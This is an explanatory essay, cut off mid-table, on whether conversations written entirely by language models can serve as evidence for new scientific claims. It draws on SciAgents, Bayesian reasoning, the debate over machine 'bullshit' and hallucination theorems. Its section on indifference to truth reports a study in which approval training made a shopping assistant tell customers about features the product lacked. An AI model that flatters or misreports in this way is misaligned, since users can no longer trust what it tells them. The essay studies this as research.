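# Can a language model's self-generated dialogue be trusted as a source of new scientific or technical claims?

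## What self-generated dialogue is, and what it means for it to be evidence

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and today's chatbots are language models with further training in answering people. Self-generated dialogue is a conversation of several turns in which one model, several copies of it, or several different models write every speaker's lines. Since at least 2024, researchers have used such conversations to propose new materials, drug treatments and research projects. The transcripts can read like the minutes of a well-run laboratory meeting. They contain claims about the world that could be true or false, such as "this compound is stable at room temperature", and a reader has to decide how much the conversation counts as evidence for each claim.

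### How a model continues a conversation

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick less likely tokens more often. Luu et al. (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Extracts Structure-Function Relationships from Plants for New Materials*, point out that some tokens stay favoured even at high temperature, which narrows the range of ideas a model produces.

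A conversation is the same process with speaker labels. To get the next turn, the software feeds in all the earlier ones. If the turns are u₁ to uₙ, the probability of the whole transcript is

P(u₁, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the earlier turns and the model's training, and on a measurement only if someone puts one into the text. The dialogue's claims tend to be true only to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones. Training has plainly done this for much of textbook science, but whether it has done so for claims that nobody has yet tested is in dispute.

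The model retains nothing between turns. In its documentation for Claude, Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, although a newer option lets the company's servers hold the history for a few minutes. According to the same documentation, developers can also write earlier turns themselves under the model's label. The label therefore doesn't show who wrote a turn, and an invented figure in turn two is passed to turn three in the same form as a measured one. In *Molecular analysis and design using generative artificial intelligence via multi-agent modeling*, Stewart and Buehler (2025) describe software that summarises or cuts the older parts of an exchange, starting from the beginning, when it outgrows the model's input limit. This can remove a caveat from an early turn but keep the conclusion it qualified.

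*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the process to improvised theatre. The range of characters that fit the text narrows as the dialogue goes on, rather than the model settling on one in advance. Labelling a speaker "materials scientist" makes the model more likely to write the kind of thing a materials scientist would write. The label may draw out knowledge the model already has, but it supplies no new facts about materials.

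### Four set-ups

In the simplest arrangement, one model writes every speaker's lines. For example, a person supplies a few lines of dialogue between a chemist and a doubtful colleague, and the model continues it, writing both the doubts and the replies in a single run of text. People were doing this for fun with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each has its own instructions, and a program passes the output of one to the other as input. Both copies have the same training, so a misconception in one is probably in the other. Developers can pair different models instead. Stewart and Buehler had a general-purpose model, Zephyr-7b-β, ask questions as a "molecular designer" while a science-trained model, X-LoRA-Gemma, answered as a "molecular engineer". But models with different names can still be closely related. Luu et al. paired BioinspiredLLM with Llama-3.1-8b-instruct,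 the model they had trained further to make BioinspiredLLM.

A larger cast usually has assigned roles: a proposer, a critic, and a chair that picks who speaks next. Developers still build systems on this plan. *GraphAgents* (2026) divides the search for substitutes for PFAS, a family of chemicals under regulatory scrutiny, among agents that break down the problem, retrieve evidence and extract design parameters. *FIG-MAC* (2026) uses specialised roles to generate hypotheses and leaves closer integration with automated experiments to future work. ("Agent" here means a model running under instructions for one job.)

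Lastly, a person can steer a chatbot. This is not strictly self-generated dialogue, since a human writes half the turns, but the transcripts look so similar that readers easily confuse the two. The person brings in outside knowledge, sometimes in ways the transcript doesn't show. In the comments on Kaj_Sotala's *Collection of GPT-3 results* (2020), one user who had posted a strikingly coherent conversation with GPT-3 explained that he pressed "redo" when an answer was evasive or nonsensical. In a later session with mathematics questions, he said, he also pressed it when an answer was wrong, so some of the accuracy in that transcript came from him. When a scientific claim is new, nobody knows the right answer, so a person pressing "redo" can select only for answers that sound right.

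### A published example: silk and dandelions

Markus Buehler's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has published some of the fullest transcripts of dialogue between assigned roles. *SciAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) began with a knowledge graph, a network of 33,159 concepts that a model had extracted from about 1,000 papers on biological materials. Software traced a partly random path between two of them, "silk" and "energy-intensive". A model in the role of Ontologist defined the concepts along the path and the links between them. Scientist 1 turned these into a proposal, Scientist 2 expanded it, and a Critic reviewed the result. One version of the system fixed the order of speakers. In another, a "group chat manager" chose the next speaker and every agent saw the full history.

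The proposal was to combine silk with pigments from dandelions. The composite would have a tensile strength of up to 1.5 gigapascals, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for ordinary silk materials, and processing it below 50 °C would use about 30% less energy. Later turns added that the material would recover up to 80% of its strength within 24 hours of damage and block over 90% of ultraviolet light. The Critic's review praised the interdisciplinary approach, raised doubts about scaling up, solvents and long-term stability, and complained that quantitative data were lacking. The whole document was 8,100 words long.

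That last complaint was apt, even though the document is full of figures, because the figures were predictions. The article describes how one might simulate and make the composite but reports no measurements of it. The precision came from the instructions to Scientist 1, which included the words "Be as quantitative as possible" and also asked for a prediction of unexpected properties. In MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024), Buehler said that the group programmed the Critic to find fault so that the agents would not all agree, and that lab work should come at the very end of the process because it is slow and expensive.

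### Four questions that one transcript can blur

A reader of the silk proposal could ask whether the claim about the composite's strength is true, whether the idea is new, whether a laboratory could make the composite, and whether the claim is worth testing. Fluent prose tends to give the impression that all four questions have been answered. The research literature also combines some of them. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) divides the merit of an idea into novelty and "valueness", which covers ideas that are correct, plausible, feasible or useful.

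The experiments of Luu et al. show how much these can differ. The group used short exchanges between two models, along with other ways of generating and ranking ideas, to design research on plant materials, and then tested several of the results in the lab. Much of the work concerned pollen paper, a sheet that curls as humidity changes.

- A model predicted that a coating of paraffin wax would stop the curling. It did. The prediction was true but hardly surprising, since earlier work had already stopped it with petroleum jelly.
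- A procedure for making paper from the leaves of the broadleaf lady palm produced a sheet of paper, after some human edits. Luu et al. say themselves that the procedure was not scientifically novel.
- A design for a folding strip called for printed hinges on alternating sides. The smooth side of pollen paper does not hold toner well, which the experimenters knew and the design ignored, and the strip barely folded.
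- A pollen-based adhesive was new, and the group made it. In a preliminary test between pieces of cardboard, the version with 2% pollen held best.

The adhesive is the strongest of these results, and researchers contributed a lot to it by choosing the procedure from several candidates and adjusting the pollen concentration.

Some recent scoring schemes keep these questions separate. *IdeaScientist* (2026) instructs its scoring model to judge a proposal's relevance independently of novelty, correctness and writing quality. But a scheme can easily omit correctness. The reviewers' form in *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) has six criteria, including novelty, significance and feasibility, but none for whether the central claim is correct. SciAgents gave one proposal, a microfluidic chip modelled on keratin scales, 8 out of 10 for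 novelty and 7 for feasibility. Neither score estimates the probability that the chip would transfer 20 to 30% more heat, as the proposal predicted.

### How far a transcript should move a probability

The evidential weight of a dialogue is how far learning that it asserts a claim should change one's probability that the claim is true. It depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of proposals of a given kind that turn out true, before anyone examines a particular one. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a source asserts claims of that kind when they are true than when they are false. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, combines them:

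odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1% of proposals for stronger silk composites are true, and that a dialogue asserts 30% of the true proposals and 10% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of three. Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are true and 9,900 are false, so the dialogue asserts 30 true claims and 990 false ones. The probability that one of its claims is true is therefore 30 out of 1,020, or about 3%. If the dialogue asserted the same share of true and false proposals, the likelihood ratio would be one and the probability would stay at 1%, however well the dialogue read.

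Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the proposals in a field are true. A claim then needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance of being true. If 30% are true, a ratio of three raises the probability to 56%. The same dialogue can therefore make a claim credible in a well-understood field but leave it improbable in a speculative one. A claim also has to be definite before it can have a probability. The two models in Stewart and Buehler's exchange repeatedly referred to a molecule's "overall stability", which Stewart and Buehler note could mean thermodynamic, kinetic or environmental stability, each with its own tests.

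Length, detail and a confident tone are evidence about a proposal's truth only if they differ between true and false proposals. When the instructions demand numbers, true and false proposals both contain them, so their presence is almost no evidence either way. Extra detail can even make a proposal as a whole less probable, since a material cannot be more likely to be strong, cheap to process and self-healing than to be strong. Tone was no guide to truth in another of Stewart and Buehler's transcripts, where a person asked X-LoRA-Gemma how to make a simple hydrocarbon interact more strongly with other molecules. The model listed four changes. The first two, a larger dipole moment and a higher polarizability, are sound. The other two are lowering the energy of the highest occupied orbital so that the molecule donates electrons more readily, and raising that of the lowest empty orbital so that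 it accepts them more readily. Both are backwards, but they are worded like the sound ones. They are examples of hallucination, a fluent and plausible statement by a model that is false or has no source. The model was small by today's standards, and a better one might hedge where it is unsure. Its tone would then be some evidence, but someone would have to show that it hedges more often where it is wrong.

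Agreement between speakers should be weighed the same way. If five turns each independently contributed a likelihood ratio of three, together they would multiply the odds by 243 and raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 71%. But each turn takes the earlier ones as input. If a second speaker, given what the first had written, would be equally likely to endorse the claim whether it was true or false, the endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. The two versions of SciAgents both arrived at silk with dandelion pigments, but they had worked from the same path through the same graph. Experiments are needed to determine whether multi-agent debate, in which several model instances read and revise each other's answers over multiple rounds, does any better.

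Philosophers of science separate how someone arrived at an idea (discovery) from what supports its truth (justification). A self-generated dialogue is certainly part of discovery, but people disagree about whether it can ever be part of justification.

Sceptics hold that the dialogue alone is not evidence. In their view, its likelihood ratio for an untested claim is so close to one that only an external check, such as a measurement, a simulation or a machine-checked proof, can change the claim's probability. Others value the dialogue as a source of ideas to test, which can help a laboratory choose its next experiment without making any particular result much more likely. The most trusting view is that well-structured model discussions have a likelihood ratio usefully above one. Its supporters point to the record of systems such as the one in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*,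 which helped identify drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia that then held up in laboratory experiments.

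## The view that dialogue alone is no evidence

Sceptics hold that a self-generated dialogue is about as likely to assert a false proposal as a true one, so reading it should not change how probable a reader thinks a new claim is. They need not think that most of what it asserts is false. A source that was always wrong would be informative, since a reader could believe the opposite. Philosophers have defended the view by asking what developers build chatbots to do and who takes responsibility for what they say. Computer scientists have contributed a theorem about how often a well-trained model must be wrong.

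### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar wants the hearer to believe something false and so has to keep track of what is true, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people are what make this town wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether that is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources) and only wants to seem sincere.

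Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They count as bullshit any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce text that passes for a person's. Either way, no step in the process is aimed at truth. On this view, ChatGPT's true sentences are bullshit too, since the same process produced them. They therefore object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has misfired.

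Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, illustrates what this means for evidence with a friend who likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he says three hours, a listener who knows the habit learns that he slept for more than three. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and says three because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing, because the friend would have said the same after any night. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is one. Landes allows that bullshit can prompt someone to investigate, as when a bored museum visitor invents a remark about a Monet and a companion looks at the painting again. But the companion then believes the remark because of what they see in the painting.

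Even if a language model is indifferent to the truth, it does not follow that its output is independent of the truth. A compass needle has no aim of pointing north and responds only to a magnetic field, but it is good evidence of direction. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, uses this comparison and adds that the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. Their conclusion is about the model's aims, and it would stand even if the model were right nine times out of ten. Landes's sleeper is a special case because nothing about the night affects the number he gives, whereas a great deal about the world affects what a language model writes, through the people who wrote its training text.

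Other replies concern the label more than the evidence. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and that the charge fails without one, since an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth but is not bullshitting. That may clear the model of a moral fault, but it gives a reader no reason to believe the dialogue. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the journal article on which the shorter piece draws, maintains that earlier critics had not fully met the argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater on its own terms. One of those earlier replies, by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), holds that models with further training for correctness appear to track truth. Wyatt, in *Output first*, builds on it with a definition that ignores how an assertion was produced: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further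 any of the inquiry's aims. A chatbot's list of five nonexistent articles would be bullshit under this definition, unlike a chatbot's review that finds real flaws in a draft. This seems a sensible way to use the word, but it is of little help with an untested silk composite, since one can apply the definition only after finding out whether the proposal was any good.

Wyatt also repeats the philosopher Florian Cova's example of a diner in Nice who orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is accurate enough that an experienced customer could guess the dish, but it makes the dish sound like far more than it is. A dialogue that calls a mixture of two known materials a "synergistic bio-inspired platform" may likewise be accurate but inflated.

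Fisher takes a middle position, arguing that models can bullshit but that suitable guardrails can prevent it. In October 2023, when given a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, ChatGPT told a detailed story that included press photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun checking its possible outputs for truth. Even if it had, such a check needs a record to compare the output with, and no record exists for a compound that nobody has made.

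Indifference also comes in degrees, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a way to measure it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|.

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice test, y is the model's answer when a user asks about the statement (1 for true, 0 for false), and r is the correlation between p and y. An index near one means that the model's answers to users have little connection with its own probabilities. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see a product's features but the customer could not. The group compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. The table shows how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature they wanted.

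| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the assistant's "yes", which was about 7.4 before the extra training and 1.4 after it. For a feature that half of all products have, a "yes" would have raised the probability from 50% to 88% before the training, but only to 59% after it. The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

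The figure of 7.4 is evidence against the view that a language model's statements are always worthless. The drop to 1.4 shows how much of their value can be lost when a model is trained for approval. However, this model was small and its training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, so 1.4 is not an estimate for current commercial systems. In the last row of the table, which is the closest case to a dialogue about an untested material, the trained assistant had no information to base an answer on but still answered "yes" about five times out of six.

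### Nobody answers for the claim

People get most of their scientific knowledge from the word of others, which philosophers call testimony. An article in The Conversation describes one account of why this is reasonable, the assurance theory. On this theory, a person who tells someone that it is raining also takes responsibility for the truth of the claim. The article distinguishes trust from reliance. A person may feel betrayed if a friend they trusted to water the tulips carelessly lets them die, but can only be disappointed by an automatic sprinkler they relied on.

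The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it. It also argues that identical texts can call for different responses, because the right way to take a text depends on the thinking that produced it. Suppose a chemist writes "this compound is stable at room temperature" after leaving a sample on the bench for a month, and a model playing a chemist writes the same sentence. Only the chemist's sentence depends on what happened to the sample.

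*AI assertion* makes the requirement more exact. To assert anything, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. Speakers in a self-generated dialogue, such as "Scientist 2" in the silk transcript, fail the second because they have no reputation to lose and do not exist outside the text.

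*Role-Play with Large Language Models* strengthens this point by describing dialogue as improvised theatre. In a game of twenty questions, a person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has an object in mind. When a model generates that line, there may be no chosen object unless the text names one, and regenerating the last answer can produce a different object that fits all the earlier replies. Similarly, when a character says "I have reviewed the data and agree", the line does not report a review that took place outside the dialogue, and the model that wrote it also wrote the claim.

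So two characters who agree are not like two witnesses who agree. Even a second character that is slightly harder on false claims than on true ones adds very little. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the first speaker's assertion has a likelihood ratio of three, and that the second character endorses 95% of the first one's true claims and 90% of its false ones. The endorsement then has a ratio of only 1.06, and a claim that began at 1% ends at about 3%. An independent witness as good as the first would have brought it to about 8%. (Some sceptics go further and argue that a closed conversation cannot add any information at all.)

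This argument seems right about testimony, but it proves less about evidence than its supporters need. We rely on thermometers even though they take no responsibility for their readings. Without a responsible speaker, we lose one particular reason for belief, which is that an expert who could lose a reputation will usually have been careful. Another reason would have to take its place. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke proposes judging language models by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness, a standard that would not require a model to be capable of betrayal. Those who trust structured model discussions appeal instead to the systems' track records.

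But readers cannot assess a model the way they assess a person. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new difficulty. For example, a person's use of technical vocabulary usually indicates years of study, and with them some experience of being wrong. A model can produce the vocabulary for any topic, including ones on which its claims are no better than guesses. A scientist who publishes a dialogue can vouch for its content, but that assurance is only as good as the scientist's checking.

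### A theorem about invented facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model can be bound to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor of text must give them some probability, but almost any that the model makes up will be false.

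The proof depends on how much probability a model should give to statements that are not in its training data. Suppose a million training documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 20% of further documents would state facts that are not in the training data. A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in ordinary writing, on average, with that same probability. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

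With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

H ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

- H is the hallucination rate, the probability that a document the model generates states a falsehood.
- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents.
- C is the model's miscalibration, which is zero if it is perfectly calibrated.
- e⁻ˢ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones among statements of this kind.
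- δ is the risk that the bound fails.

For the million documents above, M is 0.20. If the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million false statements for every true one, and the risk of failure is 1%, then the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.006, so the model must hallucinate at least 19% of the time. If its miscalibration were 0.05, the minimum would fall to about 14%.

The bound needs falsehoods to be very numerous. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the third term about 0.82 and the bound useless at this level of confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dealt with such cases by comparing the writing of text with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items are true statements and half are random errors, and the model "accepts" an item if it gives it more than a threshold probability. They proved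 that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − miscalibration.

Suppose the model accepts all the birthdays it saw in training, which make up 80% of the true items, and rejects everything else. It then misclassifies the other 20% of the true items, which is 10% of the whole test because half the test items are true. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 19.7% for a calibrated model. This is close to the paper's own example, in which 20% of birthdays appear once and the model hallucinates on at least 20% of all birthdays.

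The 2025 paper also accounts for prompts and the answer "I don't know", and it explains why further training has not removed the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Models do face something like the sanctions that philosophers of testimony look for, but these tests penalize admitting ignorance as much as being wrong.

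Kalai and Vempala point out that none of this makes hallucination inevitable. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and training after the first stage can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated, a pattern OpenAI reported for GPT-4. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but the instructions for a self-generated dialogue usually tell the speakers to propose something, so they mostly can't avoid error that way. Prompts can also make hallucination more likely. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a passage that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". Its only true continuation is a retraction, and retractions are rare in training text. Similarly, when one turn of a dialogue assumes an effect that doesn't exist, the next speaker can't continue truthfully without retracting it.

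### Whether scientific claims are like birthdays

What the theorem implies about a claim such as "this composite will be stronger than silk" depends on an assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regular facts, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. If so, a model could favour the true ones only by luck, and its assertion of an unseen claim would have a likelihood ratio of one. The sceptic wanted to establish this about new claims, but the theorem assumes it and derives a minimum error rate from it. A sceptic therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that the assumption holds in chemistry or biology.

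It clearly does not hold in many parts of science. The boiling points of straight-chain hydrocarbons rise with chain length, so someone who had never seen the figure for one of them could estimate it from its neighbours. The previous section's prediction that paraffin wax would stop pollen paper from curling was similar, because petroleum jelly had already done so. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases themselves. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about anything that follows a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, and they also exclude the lunches of people who eat the same thing in the same place every day.

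A relaxed version of their result shows that even a little pattern among the unseen statements can make the bound useless. It lets some unseen statements be up to r times as probable as the average one, and multiplies the third term by r. In the example with a million documents, an r of 1,000 raises that term from 0.0003 to 0.3. This is more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from, so the bound no longer guarantees a minimum. A follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), notes that without a further assumption about how often people write each unseen fact, the bound also becomes vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact.

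The claims do not become credible just because the bound no longer applies. If there are a million false statements for every true one, a statement a thousand times as likely to be true as the average still has only about one chance in a thousand of being true. Models also make mistakes about things that do follow rules. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this type to a poor fit between the model and the rule. Better models make fewer of these errors, but no model could deduce a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

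A single proposal can contain claims of both kinds. Pigments absorb light, so we can fairly infer from general knowledge that adding them to silk would block some ultraviolet. The claim that the composite would recover up to 80% of its strength within 24 hours of damage is harder to infer, because the figure depends on how particular molecules interact in a material that the researchers had not made or measured. Existing data may do little to favour 80% over 20% or zero. The sceptical view is strongest for this second claim. For the first, the dialogue's likelihood ratio could well be above one, but we can't tell from the transcript how far above. Finding out would require testing a large number of similar claims from the same system and counting how many were true.

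## The view that it is a source of ideas to test

On a second view, a self-generated dialogue only has to supply a proposal worth testing. Any support for the proposal comes from the test, so it does not matter whether the proposal came from a model, an expert, a coin toss or a dream. Someone who agrees with the sceptics about evidence may therefore still find the dialogue useful.

Many scientists use chatbots this way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it, which relies on the model's judgement as well as its suggestions.

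### Where an idea comes from and what supports it

In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later he told an audience in Berlin that the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire and saw chains of atoms twisting like snakes, until one seized its own tail. Some historians doubt the story, but chemists tested the ring by experiment, so the case for it never depended on the dream. If the six positions in benzene are equivalent, replacing one hydrogen atom with chlorine should give the same compound whichever atom is replaced, and replacing two should give exactly three compounds. Chemists confirmed both predictions. But Kekulé's ring had alternating single and double bonds, which implied a fourth compound with two chlorines that nobody could make, so he revised the theory in 1872.

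In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the two sides of such a story the context of discovery and the context of justification. Karl Popper had already argued in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that how an idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology and that the logic of science begins with attempts to refute it. (Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory probable, but the view does not need that part of his philosophy.)

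Neither context covers the decision to work on an idea that nobody has tested yet. Larry Laudan addressed this decision in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating pursuit from acceptance. He argued that a scientist can reasonably pursue a theory without accepting it, for instance because it has recently solved problems faster than its better-established rivals. A laboratory that has a transcript of a model's dialogue is usually deciding whether to pursue an idea in it rather than whether to accept it.

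*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies these distinctions to neural networks, whose internal numbers people can inspect but not read as reasons. Duede argues that scientists often don't need to justify a claim by pointing to such a system, in reply to other philosophers who worried that they can't. In one of his cases, a team studied knots, which mathematicians describe with both geometric and algebraic quantities. The team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, so a connection probably existed. The team then measured which inputs most affected the predictions and built a conjecture from the three that stood out. The first version had counterexamples, but the mathematicians proved a corrected one, and a reader can check that proof without knowing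 that a network was involved.

Duede requires scientists to justify the final claim by means distinct from those that produced it. A measurement would meet this condition, but a second conversation between copies of the same model would not. In his example, the network also had a measured success rate on knots outside its training data, which gave the mathematicians a reason to follow its hint. Most dialogues lack this advantage, and nobody has a comparable figure for proposals like the silk and dandelion composite.

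### When an unlikely idea is worth testing

Whether an idea deserves the cost of a test, its pursuit-worthiness, depends on more than the probability that it is true. If p is that probability, V is the value of a true result and c is the cost of the test, then

expected gain = p × V − c.

A 2% chance of a result worth $1 million is worth $20,000 on average. A test that costs $5,000 therefore has an expected gain of $15,000, even though the claim is 98% likely to be false. The test breaks even when p equals c/V, which is 0.5% here. (This assumes that a failure costs only the price of the test, which is reasonable for cells in a dish but not for a patient.)

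With a threshold this low, weak evidence can change what a laboratory should do without making the claim believable. In a field where 0.2% of proposals are true, testing one at random loses $3,000 on average at the same prices. If a dialogue has a likelihood ratio of three, about 0.6% of the proposals it asserts are true, and testing one gains about $1,000 on average, even though the claim is still more than 99% likely to be false. If the ratio is one, as sceptics hold, the dialogue can't make an unprofitable test profitable. It can still help by suggesting a proposal nobody had thought of in a field where the base rate is already above the threshold.

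So the origin of an idea matters before the test, even if it stops mattering afterwards. A laboratory has to estimate p, and the source's past record is an obvious basis for that estimate.

The cost of each test matters just as much. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, computers can check candidates at negligible cost, often as soon as a model generates them. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. When a test costs almost nothing, testing is worthwhile at almost any hit rate. In biomedicine, by contrast, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

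The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) made an extreme version of the argument in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*. He imagined a box that produces a scientific hypothesis when you press a button. Half of its hypotheses are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander thought the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, and guessed that it would remain so with a success rate of 10% or even 1%. A rate of 0.1% still seemed "pretty good" to him. He reasoned that good ideas are scarcer than tests. If Arthur Eddington had not tested relativity, someone else would have, but few people could have done what Einstein did.

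The box is so valuable because its true hypotheses are as valuable as relativity. In the formula, a V that large makes even a tiny p worthwhile. If the box's best results were like the discovery that paraffin wax stops pollen paper from curling, a 0.1% success rate would not cover the cost of testing its ideas. Alexander was writing about brilliant but unreliable people, and he cautioned that someone who sees 99 stupid ideas from a source should suspect a hidden flaw in the hundredth, however good it looks.

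A commenter on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* regretted having often used its argument to defend an unreliable thinker. The commenter wrote that communities need ways of settling which claims others can build on, and that a source can mislead people who came to it only for ideas. Alexander mostly agreed, saying that he had been thinking of books and that people filter ideas less well when they meet a charismatic person face to face. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two, since it produces text but also responds to the reader.

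### What moves a researcher to run an experiment

Park, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT be used to generate scientific hypotheses?*, suggested a practical standard for judging such ideas before anyone tests them. They call a hypothesis genuinely interesting if the conversation moves an experienced practitioner to spend time and money on a new experiment, simulation or theoretical study that they could not have thought of before. The model must also not have echoed the person's prompt or copied earlier human text. They checked for echoes by reading the conversations and for copying by searching the literature, and found the second check harder.

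A group of researchers tried GPT-4 in their own fields soon after its release in March 2023 and found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to". By their standard, conversations about battery electrolytes and magnetic materials succeeded, and one about quantum sensors was borderline. In the battery conversation, GPT-4 first suggested hydroxyl and amine groups. After the researchers told it that these were unlikely to work, it offered five alternatives that seemed legitimate to them. Some of the group were motivated to test GPT-4's suggestions in the laboratory.

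In an exercise that came closer to self-generated dialogue, the group had GPT-4 propose hypotheses as a battery expert and then refute them as another persona. They thought this could be useful to researchers concerned about the cost of experiments, presumably because getting an objection from the model costs less than running a test that fails.

The conversation about magnetic materials succeeded even though GPT-4 answered its central question inconsistently. GPT-4 suggested that magnons, which are waves in a material's magnetic order, might produce superconductivity in magnetic topological materials. The researchers asked three times whether this superconductivity would be stronger or weaker. It answered "weaker", then "stronger", then "either weaker or stronger", and the researchers noticed that the preceding exchange had biased each answer. The question may still be worth testing experimentally,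 although GPT-4's answers provide no evidence either way.

Meeting this standard shows that an expert wanted to pursue a hypothesis, but experts can be persuaded to pursue bad ones. Whether a hypothesis meets it also depends on what the expert already knew. Park and colleagues had not known that magnons could produce superconductivity at all, though theorists had published on the possibility years earlier.

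### Twelve pairs of drugs

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues tested GPT-4's suggestions experimentally. They asked it for new pairs of drugs that would harm MCF7, a widely used breast cancer cell line, but spare MCF10A, a non-cancerous breast cell line. The drugs had to be affordable and preferably approved in the United States, and at least one in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all consisting of two non-cancer drugs, and the group found none of the pairs in the cancer literature. The suggestions came from a person prompting one model, not from a dialogue between models, but the logic of testing them is the same.

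GPT-4 also selected the controls, which were two pairs of cancer drugs that it predicted would work and two pairs of other drugs that it predicted would do nothing. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that they might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves. They gave each pair a score that is positive when the two drugs together do more than the better one alone. Here are the five proposals with positive scores and the two cancer-drug controls.

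| Pair | Role | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Proposal | 4.83 | Not retested |
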